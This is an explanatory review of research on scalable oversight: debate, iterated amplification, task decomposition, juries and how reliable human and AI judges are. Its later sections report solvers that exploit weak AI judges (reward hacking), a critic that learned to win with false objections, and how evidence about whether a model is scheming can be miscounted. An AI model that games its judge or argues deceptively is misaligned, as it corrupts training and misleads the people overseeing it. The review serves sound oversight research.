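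Irving compared these theories to Newton's physics, which is wrong in general but works across a wide range of conditions. Physicists noticed where it failed long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Similarly, an AI system could tell its users that a question lies beyond the range where a theory is known to work, even if the users couldn't follow a better theory. The critic doubted that anyone could define this range precisely for a philosophical theory, and thought relying on a flawed theory would be disastrous if an adversary could exploit its errors.

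The critic's other point, that philosophical conclusions may depend on where people start, is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes more time will help. People may accept a wrong argument early and then be hard to talk out of it, and philosophers who have studied the same question for decades remain confident in opposite answers. If the critic is right, longer deliberation could entrench an error instead of correcting it.

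A third participant in the exchange thought the focus on philosophy was misplaced. Some questions have a right answer that takes a lot of work to find, and these will turn up in technical work sooner than in philosophy. Others, including much of ethics, may have no right answer, so that people can only deliberate and decide what they want. If so, extra time can't make judgements on them more accurate, although people may still care a great deal about how the deliberation goes.

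Irving's proposal gives up the questions that need slow deliberation instead of speeding the deliberation up. A judge trying to get the most label value per hour would do the same. Irving acknowledged that this is acceptable only if people can manage without the answers. If several AI systems are competing and only those that use the better theory can win, caution would be a losing strategy. He thought this outcome less likely than the critic did, but was not at all confident about it. Neither offered experimental evidence, and an experiment would be hard to design because the researchers would need to know the right answer to a question that takes people years to settle.

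## Can dividing a task let people judge its parts in minutes?

A question that would take one person years might take many people a few minutes each, if someone can divide it into small enough parts. Iterated amplification depends on this. People have supervised summaries of whole novels without reading the novels, which saved them a great deal of time. But most of the summaries were much worse than those written by people who had read the book. Errors in the parts added up, and some of what matters in a novel can't be seen in any single part.

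### From a hard question to a training example

Christiano and colleagues use the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A quick human judgement could be badly wrong, and it takes about ten years to find out how a real system performs. With iterated amplification, a person would work through the question with copies of the current AI model:

1. The person asks which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong. They can split the cost question into construction and maintenance, and split construction into finding similar projects and working out how this one differs.
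2. Copies of the model answer these smaller questions.
3. The person reads the answers and decides which design is better. This takes value judgements, such as how much extra cost a more reliable service would justify.
4. The model trains to give that final answer directly, without the intermediate steps.

In the next round, the model may be able to answer the whole cost question at once, so the person can take on a larger one. Suppose every question splits into three, and each round of training lets the model answer questions one level higher without splitting them. After five rounds, one answer from the model replaces 3^5, or 243, small ones, but the person still reads only three answers at a time.

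To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers. Christiano and colleagues tested this on artificial tasks, using a program in place of the person. The second model needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that program, whereas learning the tasks directly took tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers expect realistic tasks to need many more examples of division.

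The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because organisations often outperform individuals. Even a 10% improvement gives the model something to learn from, and the next round can build on it.

But colleagues in an organisation usually know what the project is for and can interrupt each other. In a meeting, someone who tried an idea last week can say so when a colleague suggests it. One critic compared divided work to a meeting where each person presents a report and then leaves.

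### Summarising novels in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a version of this at OpenAI by training the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book. For a sample of these steps, people either wrote a summary for the model to imitate or chose the better of two it had written.

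People took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, another 4 minutes to write a summary of it, and 1.5 minutes to choose between two summaries. When they made three comparisons on the same passage, each took less than two minutes, including the reading. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary of it took at least another hour. In the time it took to collect 100,000 judgements and written summaries of parts, people could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

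To test the summaries, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. The readers wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and about 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. But on average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Many read like lists of events, and the model often confused the characters.

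Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for any individual step. One reason is that people judged each summary only against the text the model had worked from. If that text was itself a summary with a mistake, a new summary that repeated the mistake could still earn full marks.

Wu and colleagues would have liked people to consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They didn't try this because it would have complicated the work and because their models could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. Later models can read a whole novel at once, but a person still needs 12 hours to read one.

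Training on judgements of higher-level summaries also seemed to add little. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on all parts of the book. Wu and colleagues suspect that poor inputs partly explain this, since people agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. The researchers also couldn't rule out a bug in the training code.

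### Judging one step of an argument

It is hard to tell how much of this came from dividing the task and how much from using a weak model. Experiments that use only people avoid this problem. Ought, a research non-profit, ran a project called *Factored Cognition* that aimed to break deliberation into many small tasks. A model could then learn to imitate what people do in each task and repeat it on a larger scale.

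*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review. An Ought employee read the review and made a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example, that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The employee supported the claim with smaller claims and supported each smaller claim with quotations. A second person who had read the review added quotations that might undermine the argument.

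Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A step contained at most about 600 characters of evidence, which takes less than a minute to read. At least four people judged each step, and a claim counted as true only if every step seemed likely to hold.

Across 49 claims and 2,722 judgements, accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they saw the claim with quotations, and 69% when Ought divided the argument into smaller claims. When the argument was divided, judges accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

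These figures are probably too favourable, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data. Two other rules it tried on the divided arguments gave 59% and 55%. The employees who wrote the claims also knew the experiment's purpose and chose claims that suited this kind of argument. Even so, the experiment did not establish that dividing the argument worked better than showing the quotations in a single step.

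### What a small part leaves out

A short passage can mislead when its meaning depends on the surrounding text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

Ought's judges made a similar mistake about a claim that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seemed to support the claim. The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation made this clear. According to Ought, many false claims seemed more than 60% likely to be true based on one quotation, but less than 10% likely based on the whole review.

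Some evidence is spread too thinly to notice in any one part. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details that gradually suggest love or resentment between two characters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary omits a main theme of the book. A film critic can spend a whole paragraph showing that a film is good without saying so in any sentence. In a mystery, a detail may matter only because of something revealed 200 pages later, after the person judging the earlier passage has finished.

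People also need to know what a part is for. Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to the model's instructions at every step. In a small check of 100 books and film scripts, 29 of the final summaries contained a correct answer, compared with 10 without the question. But the model has to process the whole text again for each new question.

Giving people more context takes up time that dividing the task was meant to save. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment in which each person worked on a problem for ten minutes and left notes for the next. One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document of failed attempts and spent all ten minutes reading it. The same participant made the most progress when the notes named a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The groups found the problems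 difficult, but the organisers couldn't tell whether this was because of the problems, the teams or the software.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the choice between the two transport designs depends on 20 smaller judgements, all of which must be right, and each person is right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Cross-examination in debate avoids this build-up of errors because an opponent directs the judge to one disputed step, whereas nobody does this in amplification.

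One remedy is to have three people judge each part and go with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them make a mistake, which happens with probability 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. The chance that all 20 parts are judged correctly rises to about 98%, but this takes 60 judgements instead of 20.

This works only if the three people make different mistakes. The table shows what happens when some parts mislead everyone, with each person still right 98% of the time.

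| Judges per part | Errors | Chance that all 20 parts are right |
|---|---|---|
| One | Independent between parts | 67% |
| Three | Independent | 98% |
| Three | Half shared by all three | 81% |
| Three | All shared | 67% |

In the third row, every judge gets the same 1% of parts wrong. Adding more judges would hardly help, because even an unlimited number could get all 20 parts right only 82% of the time.

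Ought's judges shared some errors. They tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. Under one rule for combining judgements, they accepted nine false claims. In eight of those cases, they did not notice that evidence for part of the claim was missing.

For example, one claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points showed that the reviewer was glad the film had spread, but not that the politics was the reason. The reviewer in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Nobody could rebut the claim with a quotation, because the problem was a reason the review never gave.

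Copies of the same AI model are even more likely to share errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that an answer is right.

The effect of an error also depends on how people use the judgements. If they reject a finished plan whenever any of its 20 parts seems faulty, they will reject a third of sound plans, just as extra checks made it harder for a good conference schedule to pass. Ought's stricter rules for combining judgements also let through few false claims but rejected many true ones.

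A book summary can still be useful with a few mistakes in it, but a single mistake may invalidate a proof or a safety argument. If all 200 passage summaries of a book had to be perfect, and each independently had a 98% chance of being so, fewer than 2% of books would meet that standard.

### When experts disagree about the parts

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at AISI imagine AI agents doing most of the research on whether the next AI model is safe to release. People or agents would combine the results into an overall estimate of the probability that this model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. An unnoticed mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

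Dividing this task still leaves questions that need judgement, which might include how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model reveals about the new model. A person can read about the experiment in an afternoon, but experts may still disagree about its relevance, and a wrong answer could invalidate every conclusion that relies on it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current oversight methods assume one person can give a clear and correct answer to each small question.

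They accept that division is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question how far this holds for safety research. Their condition is reasonable, but easier parts don't guarantee a better final answer. Suppose someone can answer a question correctly 70% of the time without dividing it. If they split it into 20 parts, must get every part right, and have a 98% chance on each, their chance of answering correctly falls to 67%.

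Even if people judge every part correctly, recombining the parts can go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

Suppose that scheming seems as likely as not at first, and that each of the ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming become 2^10, or 1,024, to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory the papers share is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would produce the same ten results as a harmless one. The probability of scheming is then about 9%. Anyone who treated the ten reviewers' verdicts as independent would underestimate the risk about ninetyfold, even if each reviewer had assessed their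 own paper correctly.

The person who combines the verdicts has to notice the shared theory, and dividing the work makes this harder because each reviewer sees only one paper. Some links are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique, but others may appear only when someone considers a whole group of papers together. An agent could select a few key papers for one person to read, but the result would then depend on the agent's selection.

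Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, where analysts draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on each other. Such a network leaves out any dependency that nobody has thought of.

### Testing whether a task divides well

To test whether dividing a task works, researchers need to compare the combined answer with one from people who had the full context. Wu and colleagues did this by paying people to read the 40 books. Ratings of the separate summaries would have made the results look better than they were.

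The comparison should also give one person the whole task and the same total time. If ten people spend six minutes each on parts of a report, one person should get an hour with the whole report. Otherwise, any gain might come from the extra time rather than from dividing the task.

Ought learned from its experiment that researchers should choose the claims before anyone builds arguments for them, fix the rules for combining judgements in advance, and show each judge the same amount of text however finely they divide the task. If division works, accuracy should then rise as the divisions become finer. Ought hoped that arguments with five levels would do much better than those with two, and that people could eventually judge claims about whole collections of books this way.

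Researchers could also give the same parts to several people and check whether their mistakes overlap. High agreement alone would not show that the judgments are reliable, because people who make the same mistake also agree.

The type of material probably also matters. In the book experiment, all six non-fiction books were among the 11 whose summaries received the highest average ratings. Six books are weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that dividing the task works better when a text states its main points openly.

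For research tasks, Bowkis and colleagues propose sandwiching experiments, which use finished research projects whose results are too recent for the AI model to have seen. They also suggest having AI agents forecast sets of related events, which would show directly whether the agents can combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other.

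## Which errors remain when evaluators have the information and the time?

An evaluator with the evidence and enough time can still misjudge a proposal. Training largely averages out random errors, but not errors that many evaluators share.

### Slips and shared mistakes

Hilton and Irving of UK AISI described the difference in a May 2025 post on human error in debate. They treat the person as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. The output is a distribution because different people, or the same person on different days, may answer the same question differently.

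Suppose a contract clause is valid, and evaluators are asked whether it is. If 80% would say yes, the other 20% are making a random error, and a majority vote of a few dozen evaluators will almost certainly be right. But if the clause uses a familiar word in an unfamiliar legal sense, perhaps only 30% would say yes. The majority is then making a systematic error, and polling more evaluators makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

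Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives the arithmetic. If five judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five judges are right. They add up to 68% if each judge is right 60% of the time, and to 32% if each is right 40% of the time. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

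A judge's average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose people are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A jury of five deciding by majority vote would be right on 99% of the first half and 16% of the second, or 58% overall, slightly worse than one judge. A very large jury would be right on about 50%.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

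A common error is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied it in people checking an AI system's answers with access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language.

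For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was. They read an answer written by GPT-4 and gave a second estimate, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a third. They knew the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

After this work, participants were right 74% of the time, about as often as if they had accepted every AI answer. The half who also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up scored 73%, as did a separate group of ten people who searched the web without seeing an AI answer.

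On average, doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than for right answers. The same thing happened among the 39 people in a second wave of the study, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), quotes several participants who had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as a sign that it was right.

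That reasoning can be reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time. Someone who finds no fault should raise their confidence to about 81%. But confidence should drop to zero when research exposes a fault, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. In the experiment it rose, which could be due to bias or to non-specialists misreading web pages in the AI's favour.

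The suggestions were also poor. For the 12 questions that the AI got wrong, subject experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well good guidance would work.

In an earlier experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes per question. The AI's answers were right on three of the four. Half the participants first read an AI-written argument for each option. They answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. The arguments did help on questions the AI had answered wrongly. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but the result agrees with Kenton and colleagues' 2024 finding that an opponent helps AI judges spot a consultant's wrong choices.

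Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 experiment in which people using an unreliable assistant beat the assistant alone. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer to the rest. The message counts don't prove this, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. If the suspicion is right, people's advantage over the assistant alone will shrink as models come to know whatever their users know.

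They warn that the bias might be weaker with expert judges or debates that run several rounds. The bias could also appear before an oversight method is applied. A person asked to check whether an AI system is safe can guess that the system will claim to be safe, and may already be inclined to believe that.

### Judges who start with a false belief

Judges can also have opinions about the topic beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people with mainstream views and people with sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They also tested AI judges with assigned beliefs, and those with detailed personas were more accurate than either the people or the AI judges without personas.

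*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, gives that account of the results. They designed a similar study around less familiar topics, such as exascale computers and synthetic embryos, on which fewer people have firm opinions than on the pandemic. Each person judged only one debate, so that no debate could influence the verdict on another.

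Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific ones, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they chose again. The researchers randomly dropped surplus responses so that about half the judges in each group began with the false general belief.

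The study analysed 507 human judgements in total, but far fewer in each comparison. The table shows the results for people who judged alone.

| What judges saw | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% | 68% |
| Consultancy on the same question | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57% | 73% |
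| Debate on a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53% | 57% |

After debate, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way, a significant improvement (p = .028). After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy did not make judges more accurate, but it raised their confidence the most.

The debate group's final score is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With 92 judges, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. This group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished nine points apart, and chance could easily produce that gap in samples of this size.

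Most of the improvement with debate was among judges with the false general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, but they still chose the wrong statement more often than the right one. Accuracy among judges with the true belief rose from 62% to 70%.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak. Judges who read a debate on one question and then answered another were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). The researchers note that this is almost the same as the 57.6% for judges who answered the debated question. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the study could easily have missed a large loss in accuracy.

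Judges who were more confident after reading a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. In a larger pool of judges who had read one, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. These confident judges made up only 28% of the pool, so training only on their verdicts would discard most of the data, and a quarter of the remaining verdicts would be wrong.

Debate improved AI judges' accuracy little overall, and its effect varied widely between models. Among judges instructed to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These figures partly reflect how each model follows that instruction. But the accuracy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48% without any such instruction.

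Deference may explain some of these failures. When Elasky and colleagues replaced consultancy with debate, a judge that tended to defer to the critic gave the same verdict in 92% of cases.

### Juries with different blind spots

A debater who wins by persuading the judge has a reason to steer the argument towards questions the judge gets wrong. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that this makes debate vulnerable to systematic error and proposes a jury as a partial remedy. A jury helps if the jurors' errors are largely unrelated, but combining their votes can make a wrong verdict more likely if the jurors share a bias.

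The earlier example shows how much a jury's accuracy depends on whether its members share blind spots. Suppose the debaters always steer towards the half of the questions on which a single judge is right only 30% of the time. A majority vote of five judges with the same blind spot is then right only 16% of the time. If instead only one of the five has a blind spot on any given question, and the other four are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 96% of the time.

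Carro and colleagues simulated juries by sorting judgements they had already collected into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident jurors, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (p = .028). The 65.3% was the highest accuracy of any method they tried with people, but it represents only two more correct groups than the simple majority vote.

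Weighted voting still often failed when most of a group's members began with the false general belief. Of these groups, 44% reached the right answer, compared with 86% of groups in which most members began with the true one.

Group discussion didn't make verdicts more accurate. In a separate condition, 127 people discussed their verdicts in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. They were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% afterwards.

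Discussion between AI judges had more effect, but it sometimes made them less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer. When agreement wasn't required, they gave up right answers more often (26%) than wrong ones (18%). Panels of seven judges drawn from several models improved from 58% to 64% after discussion. Those judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from the mixture of models.

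Different models can also share errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The five best judges made most of the same mistakes. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of all the panels of three drawn from those five scored 89.61%.

The study's formula for majority voting shows why a larger panel would not have helped much. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the share of wrong votes among K judges varies as much as it would among this many independent judges:

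K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With a hypothetical correlation of 0.8 between judges, a panel of three is equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges, and a panel of unlimited size would be equivalent to only 1.25. The formula assumes that all the judges are equally accurate.

Recruiting jurors from different backgrounds may make their mistakes less alike, but it doesn't guarantee it. Five lawyers and five engineers might all be misled by the same graph.

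### Letting the opponent place the errors

Hilton and Irving propose changing the rules of debate so that the judge can reach a sound verdict without being right about everything. They assume that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. If researchers do know where some errors are, they can try to deal with those separately.

In this version of debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as ones that people get wrong. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

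Bob will place the errors where they hurt Alice most. If she can still win, her conclusion holds wherever the real errors are, provided there are no more of them than the rule allows. Hilton and Irving say that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors the rule allows. If her claim has three separate supports, each enough on its own, Bob has to overturn all three, but if it has only one, he can defeat it by marking a single question, even if the claim is true.

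Bob couldn't write a list covering every possible question, so the debate would begin by saving a copy of him, and this copy would decide whether to mark each question as it came up. Resetting the copy after each question keeps its answers consistent, and testing it on a random sample of questions shows whether it marks too many. But the copy must already have worked out which questions are worth marking, and that could be very hard.

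Hilton and Irving point out a more serious problem with the assumption itself. "A fraction of questions" could mean a fraction of the questions people normally face, or of those that trained debaters put to them. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, and the debaters steer 90% of disputes into that 1%. The assumption is still true of ordinary questions, but people give the wrong answer in at least 90% of the disputes.

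Researchers could use the second meaning, since they can observe which questions the trained debaters reach. They would then have to assume that people rarely err on those questions, even though the debaters may have chosen unusual ones because people find them confusing.

A reader objected in the comments that the rule could make some true claims impossible to defend. The reader gave the example of a debate over whether a particular program will ever stop, with ε measured across all possible programs. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could mark all of them, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without any help from the judge.

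Another question was how to choose ε when there are no known answers to compare with people's verdicts. The respondent said that teams with more expertise and time could sometimes give better answers to a sample of the questions. Failing that, researchers could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work, then lower it a little. The respondent conceded that this "isn't amazing". It would show how much error the method can tolerate, but people may make more errors than that.

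### Training on fallible verdicts

Some errors do little harm until training starts to reward them. When Wen and colleagues trained language models on human feedback in 2024, evaluators' approval rose but correctness barely changed. More recent experiments test whether debate prevents this kind of judge hacking. They use AI judges and mathematics problems with known answers so that researchers can check the verdicts.

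In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself and stayed the same throughout training.

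In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution eight times, each time deciding whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. The critic's reward was the share of verdicts against the solver. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that directly rewarded the solver for correct answers.

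On problems kept out of training, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% when it was trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, 74.7% when a critic was added, and 77.3% when it was trained on the truth instead. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures, but this was a gain of only about two percentage points.

The results after the peak matter more, because a developer working on problems without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth. With a critic, the verdicts stayed about as reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Training with a critic is therefore safer, since it depends less on stopping at the right moment.

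Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit this judge faster. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. The extra reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

Showing the AI judge two solutions to compare worked less well than showing it one, and reward hacking began sooner. The same could happen when developers collect human feedback by asking people to choose between two answers, though results from an AI judge may not apply to people.

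In early debate runs with no word limit on critiques, the critic soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, training through debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

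A similar 2026 experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues had a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections and judge hacking got worse. That solver could already answer most of its problems before training, so the researchers apparently limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave it room to improve. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and retrained all of the model's parameters. Any of these differences might explain their better result, but neither experiment tests their effects separately.

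The researchers also tested whether a critic rewarded for the truth can correct the judge. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy, for the critic to learn what would persuade it.

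## How can we tell whether an informed judgement is correct?

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy only where they have an independent way of knowing the right answer, and every such way has faults. They can more easily measure whether judges agree with each other, keep to their verdicts and feel confident, but judges can do all three and still be wrong.

### Questions with known answers

The most direct test uses questions whose answers the researchers know and the judge doesn't. Most of the experiments with debate and AI assistance do this and measure the share of verdicts that match the answer key.

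The share of correct judgements can make a judge who approves almost everything look reliable. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), AI models checked each other's answers to exam questions. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% correctly, so a judge that approved all its answers would have scored about 81%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only slightly higher, at 84%, when it checked them. Researchers therefore also need to know what proportion of right answers the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and what proportion of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). On a set of questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of the right answers it checked, but also 40% of the wrong ones.

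An AI assistant may also have memorized a published answer from its training data. The judge it helps will then look more accurate than they would be on a new question.

### Planted flaws

A judge who correctly rejects a faulty solution may have objected to the wrong step. To check this, researchers need solutions with flaws whose locations are known. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five collections for this purpose, on subjects from medicine to programming.

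The researchers made the flaws differently for each type of problem. For university-level mathematics and science, GPT-4 added an error to a correct worked solution, and the researchers checked that the error was where GPT-4's output indicated. For GPQA questions, specialists revised most of the flawed solutions so that they might deceive a non-expert who had a search engine and a calculator. For programming, GPT-4 inserted a subtle bug, and the researchers kept the program only if it then failed a test.

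Known flaws are particularly useful in studies of debate. If judges become less accurate on harder questions, the arguments may be harder to follow, or debaters may be winning with false objections. The second is more worrying because training would then reward dishonesty. Researchers who know where the flaw is can check whether the winning debater pointed to it.

However, planted flaws may not resemble the ones that matter. A single wrong step in a sound solution is confined to one place, whereas a system trained to win approval might leave out a consideration or rely on a doubtful assumption throughout. The bugs in the faulty programs were also ones that GPT-4 had missed, and people may find different bugs difficult.

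Material that is supposed to be sound can also have flaws. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote arguments for and against each program, and programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. If the researchers had assumed these 323 arguments were sound, they would have marked a judge wrong for finding a real fault. They left the flawed arguments out of their main analysis.

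### Comparison with experts

Where no answer key exists, researchers can compare the judge with experts, or with people who had more time. The medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* show how uncertain this comparison can be. Two clinicians answered each of 319 exam questions. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong according to the official key. The clinicians could search the web and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Each clinician agreed with the key only 51% to 59% of the time.

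On 97 questions, neither clinician gave the official answer. The questions may have been too hard, or the answer key may have been wrong. The exam was also American, while most of the clinicians had trained in Britain. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right, so they excluded those questions from their results.

What experts know about the AI system may also affect their verdicts. One clinician answered all 319 questions and agreed with GPT-4's answer on 69% of the first 149. The researchers then told the clinicians that the model did badly on this set. On the remaining questions, this clinician's agreement with the model fell to 58%, and agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians' agreement hardly changed, and the later questions were different, so the warning may not fully explain the shift.

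The number of experts also matters. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition on a small selection of very hard mathematics problems. The average human team solved 19% and the AI model o4-mini solved 22%, but all the teams together solved 35%. The combined figure favours people because it counts a problem as solved if any team solved it. In practice, someone would have to recognise which team was right.

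Expert checks are expensive, so researchers usually check only a sample of verdicts, and they must choose it at random. Suppose they check 200 of a judge's 1,000 verdicts and find that 180 are right. From those checks alone, they can be certain only that the judge's accuracy is between 18% and 98%, since the other 800 could all be wrong or all be right. If they chose the 200 at random, they can be fairly confident that the accuracy is between 86% and 94%.

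The same number of checks can give a more accurate estimate if verdicts are grouped by stated confidence, checks are sampled at random from each group, and the results are weighted by group size. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. Choi and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 answers by GPT-5.5, using 200 simulated checks. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger groups got more checks, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number.

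### Later outcomes

Sometimes we can check a judgement against what happens later, such as when a forecast resolves or someone runs the program. This test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a judge gives a plan a 70% chance of success and it fails, the 70% may still have been correct. Researchers therefore need many such cases, and some outcomes take years to observe.

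Outcomes are also often missing for rejected proposals. A company that builds only the designs its reviewers approve will discover some bad approvals, but it will never learn how the rejected designs would have performed.

Computer checks can have the same gap. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a program can confirm that a mathematical object has the required properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. Some of these questions are answered over time. For example, Epoch AI keeps a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that were unsolved when it compiled the list, and 17 of them now have solutions. Anyone who recorded judgements about those problems beforehand could now score the judgements against the solutions.

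### Repeat judgements and agreement

Researchers can also ask a judge the same question again later, or ask several judges. This measures random error but can't detect systematic error.

Even as a measure of consistency, simple agreement can mislead. Suppose two reviewers each approve 95% of programs, choosing the other 5% at random. They will agree on about 90% of programs without having looked at any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

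κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

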